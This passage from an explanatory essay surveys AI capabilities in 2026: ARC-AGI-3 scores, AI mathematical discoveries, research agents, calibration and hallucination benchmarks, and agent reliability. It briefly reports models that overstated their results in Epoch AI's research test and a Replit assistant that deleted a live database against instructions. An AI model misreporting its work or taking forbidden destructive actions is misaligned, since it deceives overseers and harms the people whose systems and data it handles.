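| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
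| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The difference comes from memory. The software around a model sends it a new request each time it has to act, and the model starts with only the text in that request. In the Standard set-up, the model can pass on notes it chooses to write, but it loses the rest of its earlier reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense the record when it gets long. With the Provider Adapter, the model did better without any extra reasoning than it did at maximum effort in the Standard set-up, and it cost less to run.

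In Firestone's terms, GPT-6 Astra's shortfall in the Standard set-up was mostly one of performance rather than competence. Human players didn't have to forget everything but their notes between moves, and they would surely have done worse if they had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model, quoted the higher figure. ARC Prize now publishes both figures. It keeps the Standard set-up because the conditions are the same for every company's models, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to win under them.

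Memory doesn't explain all the earlier failures. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that a similar change raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. That is still far below GPT-6 Astra's score, so the older model apparently lacked ability as well as memory.

With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to finish the games. It has maintained from the start that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. But since September 2026, ARC-AGI-3 has no longer been one of the best illustrations of F1, the premise that AI models fail at things any person can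 do.

### Patel's question

In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, an August 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what is probably the most repeated question about B2 in the field. He said that models had memorised almost everything humans have written, yet had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He argued that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and that a cure is possible.

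Amodei said he didn't really have an answer. He thought the models already knew more facts than people, but that their skill was "not quite high enough" to put the facts together. He expected this to change soon, especially in biology, where discoveries depend on knowing many things. *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, returned to the question eighteen months later, when Patel reported that nobody had given him a good answer. The blogger had joked in 2023 that the models had probably made such connections and people just hadn't asked for them, but he was less sure by 2025.

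Patel's reasoning goes roughly like this:

- A person who knew as much as a model would make discoveries by connecting facts.
- Models know that much, and they have made no such discoveries.
- So models lack something that such a person would have.

Nobody has ever known as much as a model, so we must first extrapolate from learned people. For example, in 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers linked fish oil to thinner blood, while another linked thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation in the fingers. Hardly anyone had read both. He suggested that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's, and a later trial gave this idea some support.

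But becoming a polymath takes curiosity, intelligence and decades of work, and the same qualities help people make discoveries. A model learns facts by predicting text, which doesn't necessarily give it those qualities to the same degree, so broad knowledge is weaker evidence of them in a model than in a person.

A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, and considering each pair for one second would take a person nearly 16,000 years. Almost all the pairs would be worthless, such as the boiling point of xenon and the date a museum opened. Someone trying to make a discovery needs some sense of which facts are worth connecting, and having more facts makes choosing them both harder and more rewarding.

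So the conclusion was reasonable in 2023. Models did lack something, and it wasn't knowledge. The second step, however, is no longer true.

### The discoveries of 2026

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. With four points, the most is five pairs. Erdős thought that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the disproof.

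In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which a large part of theoretical computer science relied. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of determining whether a list of conditions can all hold together. Each condition specifies whether each of three statements should be true or false, and holds if at least one of them matches. With n statements in total, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Faster methods than trying them all were known, but under the hypothesis, the time needed by any method would still grow exponentially with n. OpenAI released its refutation on October 26 with a computer-checked proof, and other researchers found simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic reported its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, stating that a Claude model had found the core algorithm on October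 16 without human input.

A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture followed in early November. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved it with a system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

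It is hard to say how much of this is due to breadth, though breadth does let one system attempt problems from many fields. In October 2026, OpenAI posted manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, as Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI*. No mathematician knows enough to make a serious attempt at 4,000 problems across so many specialities.

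But the model made progress on only about 9% of them. Failed attempts matter less in mathematics than in most fields, because a program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof. A system can therefore try many ideas and keep the one that works, though succeeding once in many attempts is different from succeeding every time. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean*. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

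By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to be found by brute force. Something has to guide the search towards promising ideas, and knowledge of mathematics and skill in reasoning presumably both help.

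The timing suggests that models had lacked skill. They already had enormous breadth in 2023, when Patel asked his question, but the discoveries came three years later. In roughly the same period, Li found, models of a given size improved greatly on science questions but hardly at all at recalling rare facts. The leading models may also have grown, so they probably know more than they did in 2023. Still, Amodei's 2023 answer, that models had the knowledge but not the skill, looks right for mathematics.

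B2 is therefore false as a general rule. But if two systems are equally skilled, the one that knows more can probably do more, as Mowshowitz suggested.

None of these results is the sort of discovery Patel described, in which someone notices that two known facts about a disease together point to a cure. No program can check a cure the way Lean checks a proof. A researcher has to test it on patients, which is slow and expensive.

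### Research without a proof checker

AI research lies somewhere in between. A computer can measure whether a new training method works, but it can't determine which method to try. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it had asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent one by human researchers. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which hadn't seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its improvement, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models already knew of the method, which helped them do better, but they still didn't fully solve the task.

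Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a similar test without internet access and found large differences between models in how well they chose experiments and interpreted the results. No model came up with a fundamentally new method, and the best runs combined ideas like those already in the literature.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose questions with no predetermined measure of success. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power to produce a publishable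 paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines without help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

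Both human teams said the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own. The agents failed later, when they gave up on their best ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a handful of signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. One of the human authors, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

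Before Nguyen saw the paper, a copy of the model acting as a reviewer had read the agent's drafts and made the same objection, that six failed statistics don't show that nothing would work. The knowing-doing gap appeared again here, over a week of work. The agent responded to criticism like this by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, when it needed to start again with a better idea.

Some of the failures were more basic. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit by running onto a tenth page, and both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Any student can check a paper's length, so F1 still has some support.

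Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. It covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They also had their own favourite approach to the question. Several of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw mostly the same failures, except that it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. They couldn't use Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research, and GPT-6 Astra came out later.

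Their results also suggest why open-ended research is harder for these systems than mathematics. A model can use a proof checker to find out reliably whether its proof is correct. The agents had only AI reviewers, and the model's own reviewer rejected every draft. Both papers deserved rejection, but since the reviewer never accepted anything, nobody yet knows whether it could recognise a good paper.

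## Knowing what one does not know

Anyone who relies on a model needs to know how far to trust each of its statements. This is easier if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both overstated their results in Epoch AI's test.

### Measuring calibration

The standard measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers collect a model's answers along with its confidence in each one, and group the answers by confidence. For each group, they take the difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

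ECE = Σ (n / N) × |average confidence − share right|

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the number of answers in total. An ECE of 0 is perfect. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 |

ECE = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.13

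The model got 63 of 100 answers right. If its confidence had been 70% instead of 90%, and 60% instead of 70%, its expected calibration error (ECE) would have been 0 and its accuracy would still have been 63%.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that the stated confidence is useful. If the model had stated 63% for every answer, its ECE would also have been 0, but nobody could have used those figures to find the 37 wrong answers. Researchers often measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with a statistic called the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The model in the table has an AUC of about 0.59.

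ECE also leaves out questions that a model declines, because there is no answer to mark right or wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 14 models for a confidence figure even when they declined, and told them to report 0 if they had given no answer. Depending on the model, 7% to 80% of refusals came with a 0. Two Claude models mostly gave figures like 0.95 when they declined, which probably expressed confidence that declining was right.

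### AA-Omniscience

The hallucination rate takes refusals into account. It is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. The best-known source of such rates is the test that *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced for Artificial Analysis.

At launch in November 2025, the benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics. An agent running GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Models answer from memory, without tools, and are told that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partially correct and 28.0 as wrong.

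With c correct answers, p partially correct ones, i incorrect ones and a refusals, the two main results are:

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The second denominator excludes correct answers, so a hallucination rate of 81% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 81% of the time. It doesn't mean that 81% of the model's answers are false.

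That was GPT-5's rate at launch. The table shows GPT-5 alongside three other models from that time. The figures for wrong answers, and some of the others, are calculated from those that Jackson and colleagues give.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49 | about −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | about 0 |
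| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 31 | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22 | about −6 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the most questions correctly, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score because it guessed less. Even Claude 4.5 Haiku scored higher than GPT-5, with less than half as many correct answers. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

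### Which model to trust

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, has 3,000 questions and omits those that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with those from launch. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It got about 12% of the questions wrong (79 − 67), so its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly, is about 57% (12 / 21). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at a medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

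Ignoring partially correct answers, Claude Fable 5.2 attempted about 91 of every 100 questions and got 79 of them right, or 87%. Its hallucination rate is above 50%, but that rate counts only the questions it did not answer correctly. The more a model knows, the fewer and harder those questions are. A model that answered 98 questions correctly and two wrongly would have a rate of 100%. One that answered ten correctly and nine wrongly, and declined the other 81, would have a rate of 10%, although almost half its answers were wrong.

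A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, and its name suggests that it has only 1.7 billion parameters. Li's results suggest that a model of that size can recall few obscure facts.

Three versions of Claude Fable 5.2 have the highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon scored no higher than that. Since Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 4%, its accuracy can be at most about 65%, and it got at most 4% of all the questions wrong. It answers fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.2 but also gives far fewer wrong answers.

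Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer is worth one point to the user, a refusal is worth nothing and a wrong answer loses k points. Over 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12k. If Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is 60%, it gets 1.6 wrong and scores 60 − 1.6k. The scores are equal when k is about 1.8, and Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher when k is larger. Someone practising for a pub quiz loses little by hearing a wrong answer and should use Claude Fable 5.2. A nurse who needs the maximum dose of a drug should prefer the model that declines more often, and look the dose up when it does.

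The best choice may also depend on the subject. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training produces false statements, which persist because of how models are usually graded. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

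The explanation starts with the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model that does this well assigns probabilities that match how often things occur. If it has no information about a person's birthday, it should spread its probability over the whole year. It may still produce a date, because sentences about birthdays usually contain one, and that date will almost certainly be wrong. A model can therefore be well calibrated about text and make false statements as a result.

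Kalai and colleagues turn this into a proof by comparing producing statements with recognising them. Any language model can also sort true statements from false ones, if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Suppose half the statements to be sorted are true and half are random errors. If the model is well calibrated and there are many more possible errors than truths, then:

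share of false statements produced ≳ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

Birthdays follow no pattern, so nobody can tell correct ones from incorrect ones without having seen them. For facts like these, a model's expected error rate is at least about the share that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how many had not been seen at all.

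Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are avoidable, contrary to the common view. A program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to any question those didn't cover, and it would never hallucinate. They think real models keep guessing because benchmarks reward it. On most tests, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earns nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so even a very unsure model scores better by guessing than by declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

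They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and taking away t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects to earn:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses nine points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a mistake, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%, but its instructions don't include the threshold. A model that answered only when it was at least 80% sure would be following the instructions sensibly, but would lose points by doing so.

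*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that supports the claim that rewards matter. Models received some credit for saying "I don't know" during training. Moderate credit substantially reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

But benchmarks can't be the whole explanation. All developers compete on much the same ones, but hallucination rates at the launch of AA-Omniscience included 26% and 81%. In the tests by Şenol and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, declined or hedged on 86% of questions, most of which it had no way to answer. GPT-4o mini, from the same year, did so on 28%. Developers evidently have some influence over how often their models guess. The people who rate answers during training may also play a part. *Do Large Language Models Know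 What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) suggests that these raters find hesitant answers less helpful, in which case better benchmarks would solve only part of the problem.

Some evaluations now give credit for declining to answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the firm's overall index, and avoiding hallucinations counts for another 5%. A model that declined to answer every question would get a third of the available credit for this test, while most benchmarks would give it none.

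If Kalai and colleagues are right, models make up answers when they have rarely or never seen the real fact in training. A model that makes up Kalai's birthday may still know Einstein's, just as a student who bluffs on one exam question may know the answers to the others. So the invented facts people sometimes cite in support of F2 wouldn't prove that models don't really know anything.

### Forecasts and questions without answers

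Nel tested the calibration of five models on events they could not have memorised. KalshiBench consists of yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events. Nel used 300 questions settled after October 1, 2025, by which time the training text of all five models had ended.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Wrong when more than 90% confident | Reported ECE |
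|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 20.8% | 0.120 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 31.1% | 0.298 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 32.4% | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 27.7% | 0.395 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 14.7% | 0.284 |

All five were overconfident. When they were more than 90% confident, they should have been wrong less than 10% of the time, but they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time.

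The last column is much less trustworthy. Nel asked each model for an answer and for its confidence that the correct answer was "yes", so a model that answered "no" should usually have given a figure below 50%. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a figure below 50% only once, so it was almost certainly rating its confidence in its own answer. If it correctly answered "no" with 95% confidence, the calculation treated this as 95% confidence in "yes" and counted it as a bad error. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instruction, giving a figure below 50% for 177 of its 191 "no" answers. GPT-5.2's ECE may only show that the model misread the question, although Nel concludes from it that longer reasoning makes calibration worse. GPT-5.2's average confidence was about 15 points higher than its accuracy, a large gap, though slightly smaller than Qwen3-235B's 16.

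For comparison, Nel cites an ECE of 0.03 to 0.05 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. This suggests that the models of 2025 were worse calibrated than the best human forecasters, although the superforecasters did not answer the same questions and few people forecast as well. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which ordinary people and four language models estimated how well they would do at answering trivia, predicting football games and Academy Awards, and identifying drawings. Both the people and the models tended to overestimate how well they would do.

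In August 2026, Şenol and colleagues tested a few newer models and many older ones with reasoning and search switched off. The 3,000 questions were about invented people and places, events after the training text ended, very obscure facts, and documents with the relevant detail blacked out. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.14 for Claude 5 Sonnet to 0.74 for Gemma 4 31B. These figures look worse than they would on an ordinary test because half the questions had no answer a model could get right. The study had no human baseline.

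Models that declined more often weren't reliably better calibrated. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined or hedged most often, on 86% of questions, but when it answered outright, its ECE was 0.42. GPT-5.4-mini declined or hedged on only 28% and had a lower ECE, 0.37. Models that recognised one kind of gap could miss another. Amazon's Nova Pro did best of the 14 on the blacked-out documents but came tenth on invented people and places.

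### What users can tell from the wording

Even a well-calibrated model is little help if its users can't see how confident it is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, using 301 participants and three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o). Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. Users don't normally see those probabilities.

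The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the estimates of participants who read the models' usual explanations had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60. The models therefore contained fairly good information about which answers were right, but their explanations conveyed very little of it. Participants also trusted the models too much on multiple-choice questions.

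Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations. Those beginning "I am not sure" lowered people's trust, as they should. Longer explanations raised trust but didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and their AUC rose.

However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants knew little about the subjects and gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right in 39% of those cases. Participants who learned that an answer was doubtful had no better source to consult.

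Outside an experiment, people can usually look things up, and then calibration saves them a lot of work. Suppose a client has 100 questions and a choice of two advisers. The broad adviser answers 80 correctly and 20 wrongly, in the same confident tone. The narrow adviser answers 60 correctly and admits not knowing the other 40. To find the broad adviser's mistakes, the client has to check all 100 answers, which takes 200 minutes at two minutes each. With the narrow adviser, she looks up only 40 answers, which takes 80 minutes. The broad adviser knows more but is less useful to her, contrary to B2.

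The broad adviser is more useful when checking an answer is much quicker than finding one. Someone stuck on a crossword can see in a second whether a suggested word fits, so an adviser who gets 80 clues right and 20 wrong helps her more than one who gets 60 right and admits to not knowing the other 40.

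## Succeeding every time, and on long tasks without help

Suppose an agent completes a certain kind of task 80% of the time, and a failure on one attempt doesn't change its chances on the next. In five attempts, it will succeed at least once 99.97% of the time. It will succeed all five times only 33% of the time:

1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.9997

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Someone stuck on a crossword clue can try five suggestions and keep the one that fits, so this agent would almost always help her. But an airline that lets it handle refunds for five passengers needs all five to be right, and two times out of three, at least one will be wrong.

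One success is enough when people can easily recognise it and the failed attempts do little harm. Searching for a mathematical proof is like this, and so is breaking into a computer network that nobody is watching, because an intruder needs only one way in. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, says that OpenAI's model solved 20 of 22 short hacking challenges at least once. Its average success rate was 59% on another set of tests, which covered attacks from start to finish. The second set was probably harder, but counting challenges solved at least once is also much more generous than using an average success rate.

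Some long tasks succeed only if every step goes right. If such a task has 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). An agent would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time to complete the task nine times out of ten.

People also make mistakes in more than one step in a thousand, yet they build bridges and publish encyclopedias because they notice and fix most of their mistakes. An agent that makes an error in 1% of its steps but fixes nine out of ten of those errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, which raises its chance of finishing a 100-step task from 37% to 90%.

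How much checking helps depends on the work. A crash reveals a programming error immediately, while a bad assumption in a sales forecast might go unnoticed for a year. An agent that checks its own work may also miss a mistake for the same reason it made the mistake.

Repeated attempts at a task are often not independent either. Two agents could both average 80% on 100 tasks, one because it has an 80% chance on every task and the other because it always succeeds at the same 80 and always fails at the other 20. In five attempts at each task, the first agent would solve nearly all the tasks at least once but only about a third of them every time. The second would solve 80% by either measure, and its user could learn which 20 tasks to do herself.

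### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure differences like this one. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web and work with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, in which the agent talks to passengers, changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

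Each agent attempted every task five times. If p is the share of attempts that succeeded, the agent's consistency on that task is:

(2p − 1)²

This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With enough attempts, the predictable agent above would score 1 and the erratic one 0.36.

Rabanser and colleagues also measured how well agents handled reworded instructions, reformatted data and failed tools, and whether the agents' confidence matched their results. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to these changes and failures, and predictability. They report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average.

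Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed on another try, even though the researchers had turned off random word choice wherever the models' developers allowed it. Tiny rounding differences in the computers that run a model can still change its output. Most models coped well with broken tools but could fail when the same request was worded differently.

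The newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, though charging or refunding the wrong amount remained their most common violation. On GAIA, however, their confidence was no better than that of older models at separating successes from failures, and for some of the newest it was worse.

The consistency formula probably makes the trend look worse than it is. An agent that fails at a hard task every time gets a perfect 1. If its successor succeeds half the time, consistency on that task drops to 0, even though the successor is better at it. This may be one reason smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a different reason, that larger models vary more between attempts because they know more ways to solve a problem. One third of the consistency score depends on whether an agent takes the same actions each time, which might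 matter to an auditor but wouldn't matter to a passenger.

The newest models in the study were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. There is some evidence that later models succeed more consistently, at least on easier tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that takes a long series of decisions to win. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98% at that difficulty but 17% at the hardest, where the best human players win an estimated 85%.

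Results for ordinary office work fall in between. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. If we treat Astra's score as its chance of completing any one task, and assume the chances are independent, it would complete all of five such tasks about 20% of the time.

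Reliability matters more when nobody checks the work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their errors, because a person usually reviews the code. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a good assistant but still be unacceptable working on its own. They mention an AI assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, a loss that a high average success rate would not offset.

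### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It uses tasks that, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), should capture the skills needed for software engineering and research. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they take. Models attempt the same tasks. Their success rate generally falls as the human time rises, and METR fits a curve to this relationship for each model. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%.

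A logistic curve, the usual choice for this purpose, has the form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply the curve falls. Take a model with a horizon of 8 hours and b = 2/3:

| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

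This model's 80% horizon is therefore one hour. Its 99% horizon would be 29 seconds, although the fitted curve is not very reliable so close to 100%. The airline would want the 99% horizon, while someone looking for a proof might be content with the 20% horizon.

A 50% horizon of 8 hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish them in minutes. The model can also fail at shorter tasks, and in the example it fails at one in five of the one-hour tasks.

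Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's published data, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a METR estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR has limited capacity and may skip some models. When Metavert read the data in October 2026, METR had not logged an update since May 8, so there was no figure for GPT-6 Astra, released in September.

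Horizons at higher reliability have grown quickly too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a similar horizon for hacking tasks. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months for both the 50% and 80% horizons. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since surpassed the earlier projections.

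Rabanser and colleagues found little improvement in reliability, even though horizons have grown fast. If the horizon in our example grew tenfold, from 8 to 80 hours, the chance of success on a one-hour task would rise from 80% to 95%. The chance of five successes in a row would rise from 33% to 77%. So a longer horizon makes a model more reliable at any given task, but even a tenfold increase leaves a quarter of the failures on the one-hour task. Users may hardly notice the improvement if they also start giving the model harder work. Harder work doesn't explain the flat results on GAIA, though, because its tasks stayed the same.

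### Problems with the tasks and the human times

The estimates for the best models are uncertain mainly because METR has too few long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people 8 hours or less. METR added more tasks in January 2026 but acknowledged that the newest models still failed relatively few of them. If a model passes almost everything, researchers have little data on where its success rate falls to 50%. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, and its successors are harder to measure.

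The human times are also less reliable for long tasks. Paying a skilled person to spend several days on a test is expensive, so METR more often relies on guesses for these tasks, as *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out. Its author doesn't take the figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. If someone guesses 16 hours for a task that takes 8, its recorded length doubles, which can lengthen the horizon of every model that completes it.

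Even a measured time depends on who did the work. An engineer who wrote a program may fix a fault in it in twenty minutes, while a contractor who has never seen the code needs an afternoon, mostly to read it. If METR times the contractor, a model with a horizon of "four hours" may be able to replace only twenty minutes of the engineer's work.

Finally, the tasks cover only software and research. A model's horizon for negotiating a lease or planning a wedding might be far shorter, or its performance might not fit a curve like this, since the difficulty of planning a wedding has little to do with how many hours it takes.

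### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tried a more direct approach by asking models to do its employees' jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes the first attempt, in which the researcher Anson Ho gave some of his regular work to the best agents of early 2026, and they failed all of it.

Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, without help.

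In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how graders scored AI systems' work using rubrics that listed the requirements a human employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. They report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if an employee had handed it in.

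That doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to replacing anyone. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. Requirements also compound, as steps do. If a report has to meet 20 requirements and a model independently meets each one 95% of the time, it meets all 20 only 36% of the time.

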